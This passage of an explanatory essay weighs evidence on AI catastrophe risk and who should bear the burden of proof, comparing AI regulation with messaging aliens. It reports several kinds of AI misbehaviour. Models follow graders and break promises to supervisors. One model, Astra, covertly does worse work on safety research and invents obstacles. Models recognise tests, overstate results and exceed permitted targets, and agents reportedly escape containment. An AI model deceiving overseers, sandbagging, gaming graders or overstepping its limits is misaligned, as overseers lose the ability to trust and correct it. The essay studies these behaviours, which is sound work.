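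In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to create the conflict. The researchers come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They wanted to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour followed. They had a language model write thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts, then further trained the model they were studying on those documents. They did this because a capable model may disbelieve a statement in its prompt or recognise that it is being tested.

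One copy of the model learned from these documents that OpenAI's grader gives higher marks for double quotation marks in code, while the company's leadership wants single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The choice makes no difference to how a program runs, so if each copy adopts the style its documents say the grader rewards, it is following the grader over the leadership. The documents have to describe both preferences because, in early trials that described only one, models tended to infer that everybody else wanted the same thing.

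The team trained 36 such copies at each of four stages in the development of o3, an OpenAI model, using versions that had not yet had safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, copies from later stages sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and a fictional European law, though the increase was doubtful on some tests. When two of those other parties disagreed, the stage of training made comparatively little difference. This helps rule out the innocent explanation that later versions had only learned the documents better, because that should have affected the results for every pair of parties.

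The more troubling result comes from a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a tool it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described the company's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Stage of training | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
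|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which puts the model under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

The late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it was trained on the documents, so training it on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. Training it on documents saying that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, by a large amount. An optimist could fairly say that such a model will be honest if its grader rewards honesty. But graders make mistakes and cannot check everything, and a model that is honest for the sake of its score has no reason to stay honest when dishonesty would not lower that score.

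The team tested the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. On the simplest coding test, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the team blames mostly on weak training of that model. The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On a question of style, one of these shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model, and the other by 15 points, compared with 2.

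The trend over training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and at least one outside attempt to repeat it has failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their own documents extensively before the method worked. Their warning is reasonable, but the Olmo result should still slightly reduce any concern raised by the o3 result.

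If the danger is real, training on scores should often produce models that pursue the score, or something close to it, instead of the intended aim. But this could easily happen in a safe world too. Pursuing high scores is very different from seeking power, and safety training might have removed much of the tendency. A likelihood ratio of 2 seems about right, though perhaps slightly too high.

The result bears mainly on the third of Carlsmith's six premises, that it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power than to build attractive ones that would. He gave it 40 per cent, or odds of 2 to 3. A likelihood ratio of 2 makes the odds 4 to 3, or 57 per cent, and raises his total from 5.1 to 7.3 per cent. A reader who began at 10 per cent for that premise would move to 18 per cent, and her total would rise from 1.3 to 2.3 per cent. The gap between their totals would grow from about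 4 percentage points to 5, even though both applied the same ratio.

### Why a trait spreads in training

Whether grader-following will keep growing depends on what causes it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared training to natural selection. Work like this turns that analogy into equations that people can check against real training runs.

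A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how training can select for a trait that nobody set out to encourage. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's attempts include reasoning about its grader, and those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the rest. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, every round multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 60/50, or 1.2, which is the same arithmetic as in Bayes' rule. The odds start at 1 to 9, and the reasoning appears in about 41 per cent of attempts after ten rounds and 81 per cent after twenty.

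A trait can also spread without helping, if it tends to occur alongside one that does. Biologists call this hitchhiking. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits any change in the average level of a trait into two parts: selection, meaning that the trait correlates with success, and changes in the trait itself as it passes from one generation to the next. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. They froze part of the model so that the same text always produced the same features, which left selection as the only possible cause of change. The equation accurately accounted for the changes over 20 training steps. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether its average level would rise or fall, but the size and path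 of the change varied from feature to feature.

None of this is bad in itself, since kindness would spread in the same way if graders rewarded it. Based on this framework, Van der Weij and colleagues expect that, for a fixed amount of training, more variety will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 rounds of training. If they all use one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task gets 1,000 rounds of reinforcement. If the developer spreads them over 100 kinds of task, each such trick gets ten rounds, but working out what the grader wants helps with every task and still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reached the same conclusion even for reward-seeking that starts out very rare. In that model, multiplying the variety of training by a fixed amount can offset each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking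 is at the start.

This could explain why o3 showed the effect and Olmo did not, if o3's training was longer or more varied. But someone would have to show that difference in training, because people could use an untested explanation like this to defend almost any theory after a failed replication. The cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model for equally long, one on varied tasks and the other on narrow ones, and then apply Højmark and colleagues' method to both.

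### Covertly worse work on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen its model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, so they gave it matched coding tasks and varied only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was making AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

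The drop may have a fairly innocent explanation. It went together with ethical doubts on the model's part, and safety research often involves work that sounds bad, such as teaching a model to get past its monitors to study the problem. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A model that applied ordinary scruples clumsily might produce the same numbers. The gap is also only six points, and Astra mostly failed the tasks under either description.

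But scruples only explain why the model held back. They don't explain why it hid that it was doing so. An employee who secretly does poor work because of a moral objection has a defensible motive, but her employer still can't rely on her. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so the result is better evidence about the fourth step of the feared sequence, in which people notice too late, than about whether the model has dangerous aims. The behaviour is also a practical problem for companies that hope to use AI to make later systems safe, because they need it to do that work properly.

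If the danger is real, we would expect AI systems to covertly resist safety work at some point. In a safe world, such resistance would be less common but not very surprising, because training instils scruples so crudely. This evidence is probably stronger than the grader result, but we should not simply multiply the two likelihood ratios. Both results may come from the same pressure in reinforcement learning, in which case each adds little to the other.

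### Findings of good behaviour

Astra did well on other tests. After a model went beyond its task, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible job and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

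A fall from 48 per cent to zero is a large improvement, and people who think developers can fix such problems as they appear would have predicted it. But if OpenAI had made 100 attempts, for example, the rule of three means that a true rate of up to 3 per cent would still be compatible with the result. A more serious doubt is that Astra may have done better because it recognised the test. According to the newsletter Transformer, Astra's written reasoning shows much more awareness of being tested than Sol's did. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may be aware of being tested even more often than its written reasoning shows.

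### Reading a model from the inside

If people could read a model's aims directly, they would not have to infer them from its behaviour. Interpretability is the study of how models work internally. A model consists largely of simple units called neurons, whose activity depends on the input. Most researchers had come to think that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts and so cannot be understood alone. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if their positive and negative activity count separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent.

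One of the best-known mixed neurons came from an early image-recognition model and responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported separately in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

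Critics are less impressed with the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis. His 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent may be compatible, just as a person can know what nearly every word in a legal contract means and still not know what the contract commits her to.

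Model size makes the evidence harder to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which fits the optimistic picture. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

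Readable neurons would help people notice bad aims in time, but they are not evidence about what aims training produces, since a model with bad aims could also have readable neurons. There is some early evidence that examining a model's internal activity can reveal things that its behaviour doesn't show. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In a later Claude model, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training scores.

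This progress should lower the probability of the fourth step somewhat. The probability would fall a good deal more if researchers could reliably find an aim that someone else had hidden in a large model.

### A test of AI as a researcher

The AI Futures Project's fears depend on AI that can improve AI, so evidence about that ability matters whatever one thinks about AI's aims. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method gives, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up.

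Such poor results would be surprising if AI were about to take over AI research entirely, so they are evidence for slower progress. It is harder to judge how strong this evidence is, because inventing a new method is one of the hardest parts of research, and a company could speed up its work a lot by automating the rest. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so nobody can tell how much of their work was original.

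The test is stronger evidence about when a catastrophe might happen than about whether one will. Someone who expected a catastrophe within two years should now expect it later, and the total risk also falls if people use the extra time well. But a failure in 2026 is little evidence of what models will do in 2036. The exaggerated write-ups are slight evidence of greater danger, because a company that relied on AI for safety research would want honest reports above all.

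### Whether the results carry over to stronger systems

Both sides can object that all these experiments used models too weak to be dangerous. Sceptics can also dismiss the grader-following in o3 as an oddity that developers will train away, and worried people can say that Astra behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Recognising tests can make a pass much weaker evidence. Suppose a well-meaning model passes a safety test 95 per cent of the time, and a misaligned model that does not recognise the test passes 20 per cent of the time. A pass is then 4.75 times as likely from the well-meaning model. If the misaligned model instead recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well on those, it passes 92 per cent of the time. A pass is then only 1.03 times as likely from the well-meaning model, so the test is nearly useless for telling the two apart.

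Something like this may already have happened. Apollo Research tested Astra early and, according to Transformer, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested made the test results much less useful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, reaches a similar conclusion about models that please graders. Such a model may score highly on safety tests because it is being tested.

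When a model recognises a test, people learn little if it behaves well, but they probably learn something if it misbehaves anyway. The possibility that a model recognised the test therefore weakens good results more than bad ones. This does not justify counting only the bad results, because a test is poor if no result could ever reassure anyone.

Several experimental designs would help. Researchers can measure behaviour during ordinary work, where a model has no particular reason to suspect a test, and vary one detail, as OpenAI did with the stated purpose of its coding tasks. They can use training instead of the prompt to change what a model believes about its situation, as Højmark and colleagues did, although those researchers doubt that this will keep working if models learn to notice it. One team can also hide an aim in a model or leave the model unchanged, then ask a second team to work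 out which the first team did. If the second team keeps succeeding as models grow, its finding no hidden aim in a new model is some evidence that the model has none.

The argument for carrying results over to later models would also be much stronger if researchers predicted the next model's behaviour before it existed. A trend noticed afterwards, in four versions of a single model, could be an accident of that model. If researchers published a forecast of how far each of the next three models would side with its graders, and were right each time, it would be hard to dismiss the trend as an accident.

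No experiment, including these, can give a model a real opportunity to overpower humanity and record what it does, so people will always have to extrapolate from what models do with smaller opportunities. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework may eventually help with that, but it does not yet predict a much stronger system's goals.

### Questions that could change people's minds

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the large forecasting tournament, published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed strongly about that risk. The worried group were experts on AI or its risks, and the sceptical group were mostly superforecasters. The worried group's median probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The institute asked the two groups to look together for questions whose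 answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates as much as possible.

One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, or a similar organisation would find that leading models had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The study calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between the groups by about 5 per cent, or one percentage point out of twenty. The discussions did not move either group much towards the other.

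Even such a dramatic finding would settle little. A worried person who already expects models to gain these abilities has largely allowed for it in her estimate of 20 per cent. A sceptic can accept the finding and still think that people would respond in time, so it would change his view of one step in the argument but not the others. Carlsmith and his reader were in much the same position after the grader experiment.

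The question runs until 2030, but events have already begun to bear on it. *Media Monitor* refers to revelations in the summer of 2026 that large groups of AI agents at leading companies had escaped containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies noticing. These escapes make a positive answer more likely than it seemed in 2024, but they don't settle the question, because a system can escape badly built containment without being able to support itself or resist shutdown. By the study's estimate, even a clear yes would resolve almost none of the disagreement.

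The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years. Severe effects included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for existential catastrophe by 2100. They still suggest that much of the disagreement is about how soon and how suddenly AI could do great harm. If so, experiments on the speed of AI research, like Epoch AI's, may narrow the disagreement more than further examples of models behaving badly.

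The table sorts possible findings by how they should change an estimate of the danger. The ratings are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can consider how often they would expect that finding in a safe world.

| Finding | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models from several developers side more with their graders as training continues, as researchers predicted in advance | Up | An accident of one training run could not explain it |
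| Models secretly do poor work in ordinary use, where ethical doubts cannot explain it | Up | It removes the most innocent reading of the result on safety research |
| Developers train a bad trait away, and it returns in a different form in the next model | Up | Correction would be hiding the trait instead of removing it |
| Teams repeatedly fail to find aims that others have hidden in large models | Up | People would be likely to notice a real case too late |
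| Teams reliably find such aims, and continue to do so as models grow | Down | People could correct a system before it gained power |
| Grader-following fails to appear in most other models, including those with long and varied training | Down | Training on scores would not usually produce the feared attachment to scores |
| Stronger models behave better in ordinary work that they cannot distinguish from a test | Down | Awareness of being tested could not explain the improvement |
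| Several more generations of models fail to match recent human research methods | Down for the next few years, less for the long run | Rapid self-improvement looks further off |
| A model passes a safety test that it recognises | Hardly any | A misaligned model would probably pass as well |
| A model misbehaves after researchers instruct it to | Hardly any | It shows what the model can do, which both sides mostly accept, and little about its aims |
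| A new model solves harder mathematics or writes more code | Little by now | Both sides expect it |
| Another year passes without a catastrophe | Little | Most worried people do not expect one from present systems |

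## Who has to prove what

The worried and sceptical forecasters may well still disagree in 2030. Meanwhile, people have to decide which messages to send and which AI systems to build. If the evidence doesn't settle a question, one side wins by default, so much of the argument in both disputes is about which side that should be.

### Burden and standard

The burden of proof determines which side loses if neither proves its case. The standard of proof is how much the side with the burden must show. In American law, the burden for a new drug is on the company, which must show the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. A dietary supplement generally needs no such approval, and the burden is on the agency to show that the product is unsafe before ordering it off the shelves. An herb that nobody has studied therefore can't be sold as a drug but can generally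 be sold as a supplement.

In court, a civil claimant usually wins if the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The same calculation applies to hazards. Someone who thinks that wrongly allowing a message to the stars is a million times as bad as wrongly forbidding one should allow it only if the chance of harm is below about one in a million. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still want different standards, because they disagree about how bad silence or delay would be.

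When a hazard has no precedent, the outcome often depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose everyone agrees that a message may be sent if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a million, but the evidence is compatible with anything from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Neither side can prove its case, so the message is blocked if the sender has to show that the risk is below the limit, and allowed if the objectors have to show that it is above. By contrast, engineers who doubt a new bridge can keep testing it until all the plausible values lie on one side of the limit, and then it hardly matters who had the burden.

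### Consultation before sending

The statement on messages to aliens that Musk signed came out in February 2015, just before a session on active SETI at a large scientific meeting in California. Dozens of scientists and others also signed it, including Brin but not Hawking. They argued that nobody can know how an ETI would react, and warned of "unknown and potentially enormous implications and consequences", as quoted in National Geographic's *If it's too late for Earth to hide*.

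The statement contains two different demands. One passage, quoted in The Space Review, calls for a worldwide "scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sends a message. Another, quoted in Associations Now (2015), says that the decision must rest on "a worldwide consensus". If a discussion is enough, senders may go ahead after explaining their plans and listening to objections. If they need a consensus, they have to persuade nearly everybody, and the article in The Space Review expresses doubt that the world could reach a consensus on anything.

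Brin mostly argues for holding the discussion. He told reporters that half a billion people would probably tune in, and that he could not understand why the other side didn't want it. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) compares such a discussion to debating an environmental impact statement. An American agency that wants to build a road must publish the likely damage and respond to comments, but the law on impact statements does not forbid building a damaging road. This burden is light enough for senders to meet.

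Billingham and Benford's moratorium on transmitting would last until there was a consensus. They reason that transmitting may be unwise because nobody can say the risk is zero, and they cite NASA as a precedent. NASA could not rule out that samples from other worlds would carry dangerous organisms, so it has an office that sets rules for bringing them back, and it quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts when they returned. But NASA still sent the astronauts to the Moon, so the precedent supports precautions more than a moratorium. Precautions are also harder to take with a message, because nobody can quarantine it.

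Shostak objects that the senders could never meet this burden. He said he did not know what "the decision metric" would be for permitting a message. The science journalist Keith Cooper reports that Shostak also argued that any symposium on the risks would have to oppose transmitting, because some risk remains as long as nobody understands how aliens behave. If so, requiring consultation would amount to a permanent ban.

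Shostak is right if the standard is zero risk, and Billingham and Benford's wording suggests that it is, but a less strict standard is possible. Gertz's proposed law would allow any signal no stronger than a television broadcast, and a sender can show by calculation that a message is within that limit. Senders could also publish each transmission's power, frequency, bandwidth and other details, as Billingham and Benford ask elsewhere in their paper, so that others can work out who could detect it. Billingham and Benford complain that past senders have not done this to the standard of a scientific journal.

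Shostak's objection is much stronger for a powerful transmitter, because nobody has named a finding that would satisfy the critics, though Cooper tries to. He wants senders to wait while telescopes and small probes survey the nearest planets, and he bets that by 2100 people will have found any life within 50 light-years. A probe travelling at a fifth of the speed of light would reach Luyten's Star in 62 years. His plan gives the moratorium an end, but the survey might not help senders much. Messaging planets where it found nobody would be safe but pointless, and people would still have to guess the intentions of anyone it did find.

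The same difficulty arises if the burden of proof is on the objectors. Neither side can show whether an unknown civilisation would do harm, so requiring objectors to prove danger would permanently allow strong messages, just as requiring senders to prove safety would permanently ban them.

The law currently places no burden of proof on senders, but the owners of large telescopes informally do. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* complains that opponents have determinedly kept would-be senders from getting time on powerful instruments. A sender turned away this way has no published standard to meet and nowhere to appeal.

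### Replies and unprompted messages

Almost everyone in the field accepts that consultation should come before any reply to a confirmed signal. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026) says that scientists who confirm a signal from an ETI should not reply until international consultations have taken place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. A separate agreement is supposed to set the procedure. A footnote excludes messages sent before any signal has been confirmed.

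The declaration is voluntary. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes how the declaration's drafters argued over the clause on replies. An October 2024 draft was stricter than the previous declaration from 2010, and the drafters offered milder wording in August 2025. The draft they took to the committee that autumn included the current bar on replies. They also decided that no organisation should sign the declaration, because they wanted it to describe good practice for the whole field.

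Vakoch argues for treating replies differently. He told Boyle (2026), in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*, that "everything changes" once people detect a signal. The United Nations has so far refused to make the subject a priority, but after a detection it would take notice, and a globally representative assembly could decide how to respond. Until then, he thinks, experts who already see the question's importance should keep trying to make contact.

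This explains why a consultation is hard to arrange before a detection, but it doesn't show that one is less necessary. Billingham and Benford argue that if people should consult before answering a civilisation whose signal they can study, it is even more important to consult before writing to one they know nothing about. A reply might also reveal less than an unprompted message would, because a sender who aimed a signal at Earth probably knows about us already.

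A better defence of the difference is that a reply is far more likely to reach somebody, since an unprompted message goes to a star where probably nobody lives. If consulting the whole world takes a lot of effort, people can reasonably reserve it for messages to a star where they know somebody has been transmitting. But Vakoch can't use this defence without admitting that his own messages will almost certainly reach nobody. The difference between the two cases shrinks as a sender's chance of making contact rises.

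The footnote also leads to an odd result if the message to Luyten's Star draws an answer in 2042. Under the declaration, Vakoch's team should then wait for international consultations before replying, although they needed nobody's permission to send the first message. By then it would be too late for the assembly to decide whether to make contact at all, which is the question opponents care about most. Stricter treatment of replies is reasonable when first messages are occasional and faint, but hard to defend when a transmitter is strong enough to have a real chance of success.

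### Three proposals for AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at most intellectual work. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people endorsed the statement, including five Nobel laureates.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass but reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported it.

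Developers can also make a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The table compares all three approaches, with the bill's two parts on separate lines.

| Proposal | Who must show something | What they must show | To whom | How strongly | Result if nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Supporters of building superintelligence | That it will be safe and controllable, and that the public wants it | Scientists and the public | "Broad" consensus and "strong" support | No superintelligence |
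| 2026 bill: superintelligence | Nobody | Nothing would lift the ban | – | – | No superintelligence |
| 2026 bill: other advanced AI | Developers | That their plans and systems meet federal rules | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department would decide | No public release |
| OpenAI's safety cases | The company's own staff | That the risks of training or using a model are acceptable | The company's leaders | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | The model should not go ahead |

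The 2025 statement, like the 2015 statement on messages, asks for a consensus without saying how many dissenting scientists would prevent one. A consensus on AI is easier to reach because researchers can test AI systems, but the views of the forecasters who spent months discussing the risk hardly converged. Public opinion would be easier to measure. A comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of people wanted no superhuman AI until somebody had proved it safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

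The bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A government that never filled the posts could therefore turn the pause into a ban, whatever the evidence on safety.

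*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the ability to automate AI research. The bill proposes prison terms of up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In a criminal trial, the government would still have to prove that the defendant's system had such a trait, but not that the system was dangerous, because Congress would already have decided that the trait was dangerous.

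Safety cases are older than the AI dispute. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case and needs a regulator to accept it. Some risk may remain, but the operator must show that reducing it further would cost far more than the improvement was worth.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. The company reports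 that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, so the burden of proof is having some effect.

The main weakness is that the company judges its own case. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and company leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its recommendations. Leaders who expect to profit from a release have an obvious reason to find the evidence sufficient. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, began to evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. This should make a weak case harder to hide, but an oil company also needs a regulator to accept its case. OpenAI has itself asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

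### Putting the burden on those who would restrict

Some people think that anyone who wants to restrict AI should have to prove the restriction is needed. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that Sanders' bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. It points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers, two traits the bill lists. By their own description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built. It would also punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

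The point about existing systems is a serious criticism of the drafting. The general principle that the law should wait for harm works when people can recover from the harm. For example, a carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes after the first accidents. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be able to act on the proof it provided.

Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a government justify costly restrictions is easier to defend. Supporters could meet it without waiting for a disaster, for example by testing how models behave when the test setup suggests that nobody is checking.

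Restrictions also have drawbacks. Casar hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs, and a pause would delay any that depend on more advanced systems. Supporters of a pause also have not shown that it would make anyone safer. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. If Chinese companies carried on, the pause might only change who built the dangerous system. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but would not delay the pause until they were reached. Casar replies that no other industry relies on voluntary promises based on each company's own tolerance for risk.

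One good reason to put the burden on developers is that they have most of the evidence. Lawmakers and courts sometimes put the burden on whichever side can most easily get the facts. An AI company has the model, its training records and its test results, and outsiders see only what the company chooses to show them. A company that has to make a case before it can proceed has a reason to run tests and disclose the results.

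This reason hardly applies to active SETI. Senders know the most about their transmitters and should have to publish the details, but they know no more than their critics about what an ETI would do. Requiring AI developers to prove safety would produce evidence that might one day settle the question, whereas requiring it of senders would mostly just stop them from sending. That may be the right result, but its supporters should defend it as a ban.

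### When anyone can act alone

A burden of proof protects people only if it binds everyone who can act. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several well-meaning groups, each able to take a step alone that would affect all the others. If nothing binds them and each group follows its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for everyone.

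Suppose a message would in fact be dangerous, ten groups could each send it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group sends it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The message goes out even though none of the groups is reckless or selfish, because the decision falls to the most optimistic group, which is the one most likely to be mistaken. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts with a similar problem at auctions, the winner's curse. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

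Bostrom and colleagues' remedy is a principle of conformity, under which a group that could act alone defers to the judgement of the others, for example by taking a vote. The table uses the same 10 per cent chance of error, and its last column shows what happens if every group has a veto and the message is harmless.

| Number of groups | Dangerous message sent if any group can act alone | Dangerous message sent if a majority must approve | Harmless message blocked if every group must approve |
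|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 27% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% | almost zero | 99.5% |

The last column is a problem for the 2015 statement. If a worldwide consensus means that everyone must agree, the most fearful group decides, and its judgement is no more reliable than the most hopeful group's. A majority vote keeps either group from deciding alone, but it is more reliable only if the groups judge independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed argument, for instance that it is too late to hide, they will be wrong together 10 per cent of the time, and voting will not lower that rate.

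The number of possible senders depends on how strong the signal is. Shuch (2015), in *Who Speaks for Earth?*, says that many institutions, businesses and individuals can now afford the equipment to send a message. Most of them could send only faint ones. Billingham and Benford estimate that a beacon able to reach a civilisation 1,000 light-years away would cost between 1.2 and 6.8 billion dollars, and Cooper notes that few existing transmitters are powerful enough to reach even nearby stars. The curse is therefore worst for faint messages, which matter least. A rule on strong messages would need to bind only the owners of a few large dishes and radars, at least until such equipment becomes cheaper.

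Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can build the most capable AI systems. That makes an agreement easier to imagine, but these companies also stand to make a great deal of money, so they do not fit the assumption of pure goodwill. They also influence each other in a way that senders do not. If one company judges the risk acceptable and goes ahead, a more cautious rival may follow rather than leave the lead to a company it trusts less. A company that voluntarily defers under these conditions risks losing both money and the lead, so the remedy would probably have to be a law or a treaty.

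David Hornbein argues against deferring to the group in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (2020), on the grounds that people who act without general approval have often done good. He points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. A rule of deferring to the profession would have stopped the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, for example, who in 1847 made the staff of his Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in chlorinated lime. Most doctors saw no reason to do this, but far fewer mothers died after he required it.

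The wrong group may also be voting. Radio astronomers, the members of the United Nations and the whole human race could each vote differently on sending a message, and Bostrom and colleagues' calculation cannot determine whose votes should count. A vote among AI companies would leave out nearly everyone who bears the risk.

The historical objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea. It is weaker for active SETI and AI. Semmelweis could watch the death rate in his ward and stop if it rose, but nobody can recall a message, and a developer may be unable to correct an AI system that has gained power. For AI, this supports requiring outside approval before irreversible steps, while leaving researchers free to disagree and to experiment on systems they can still switch off.

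## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

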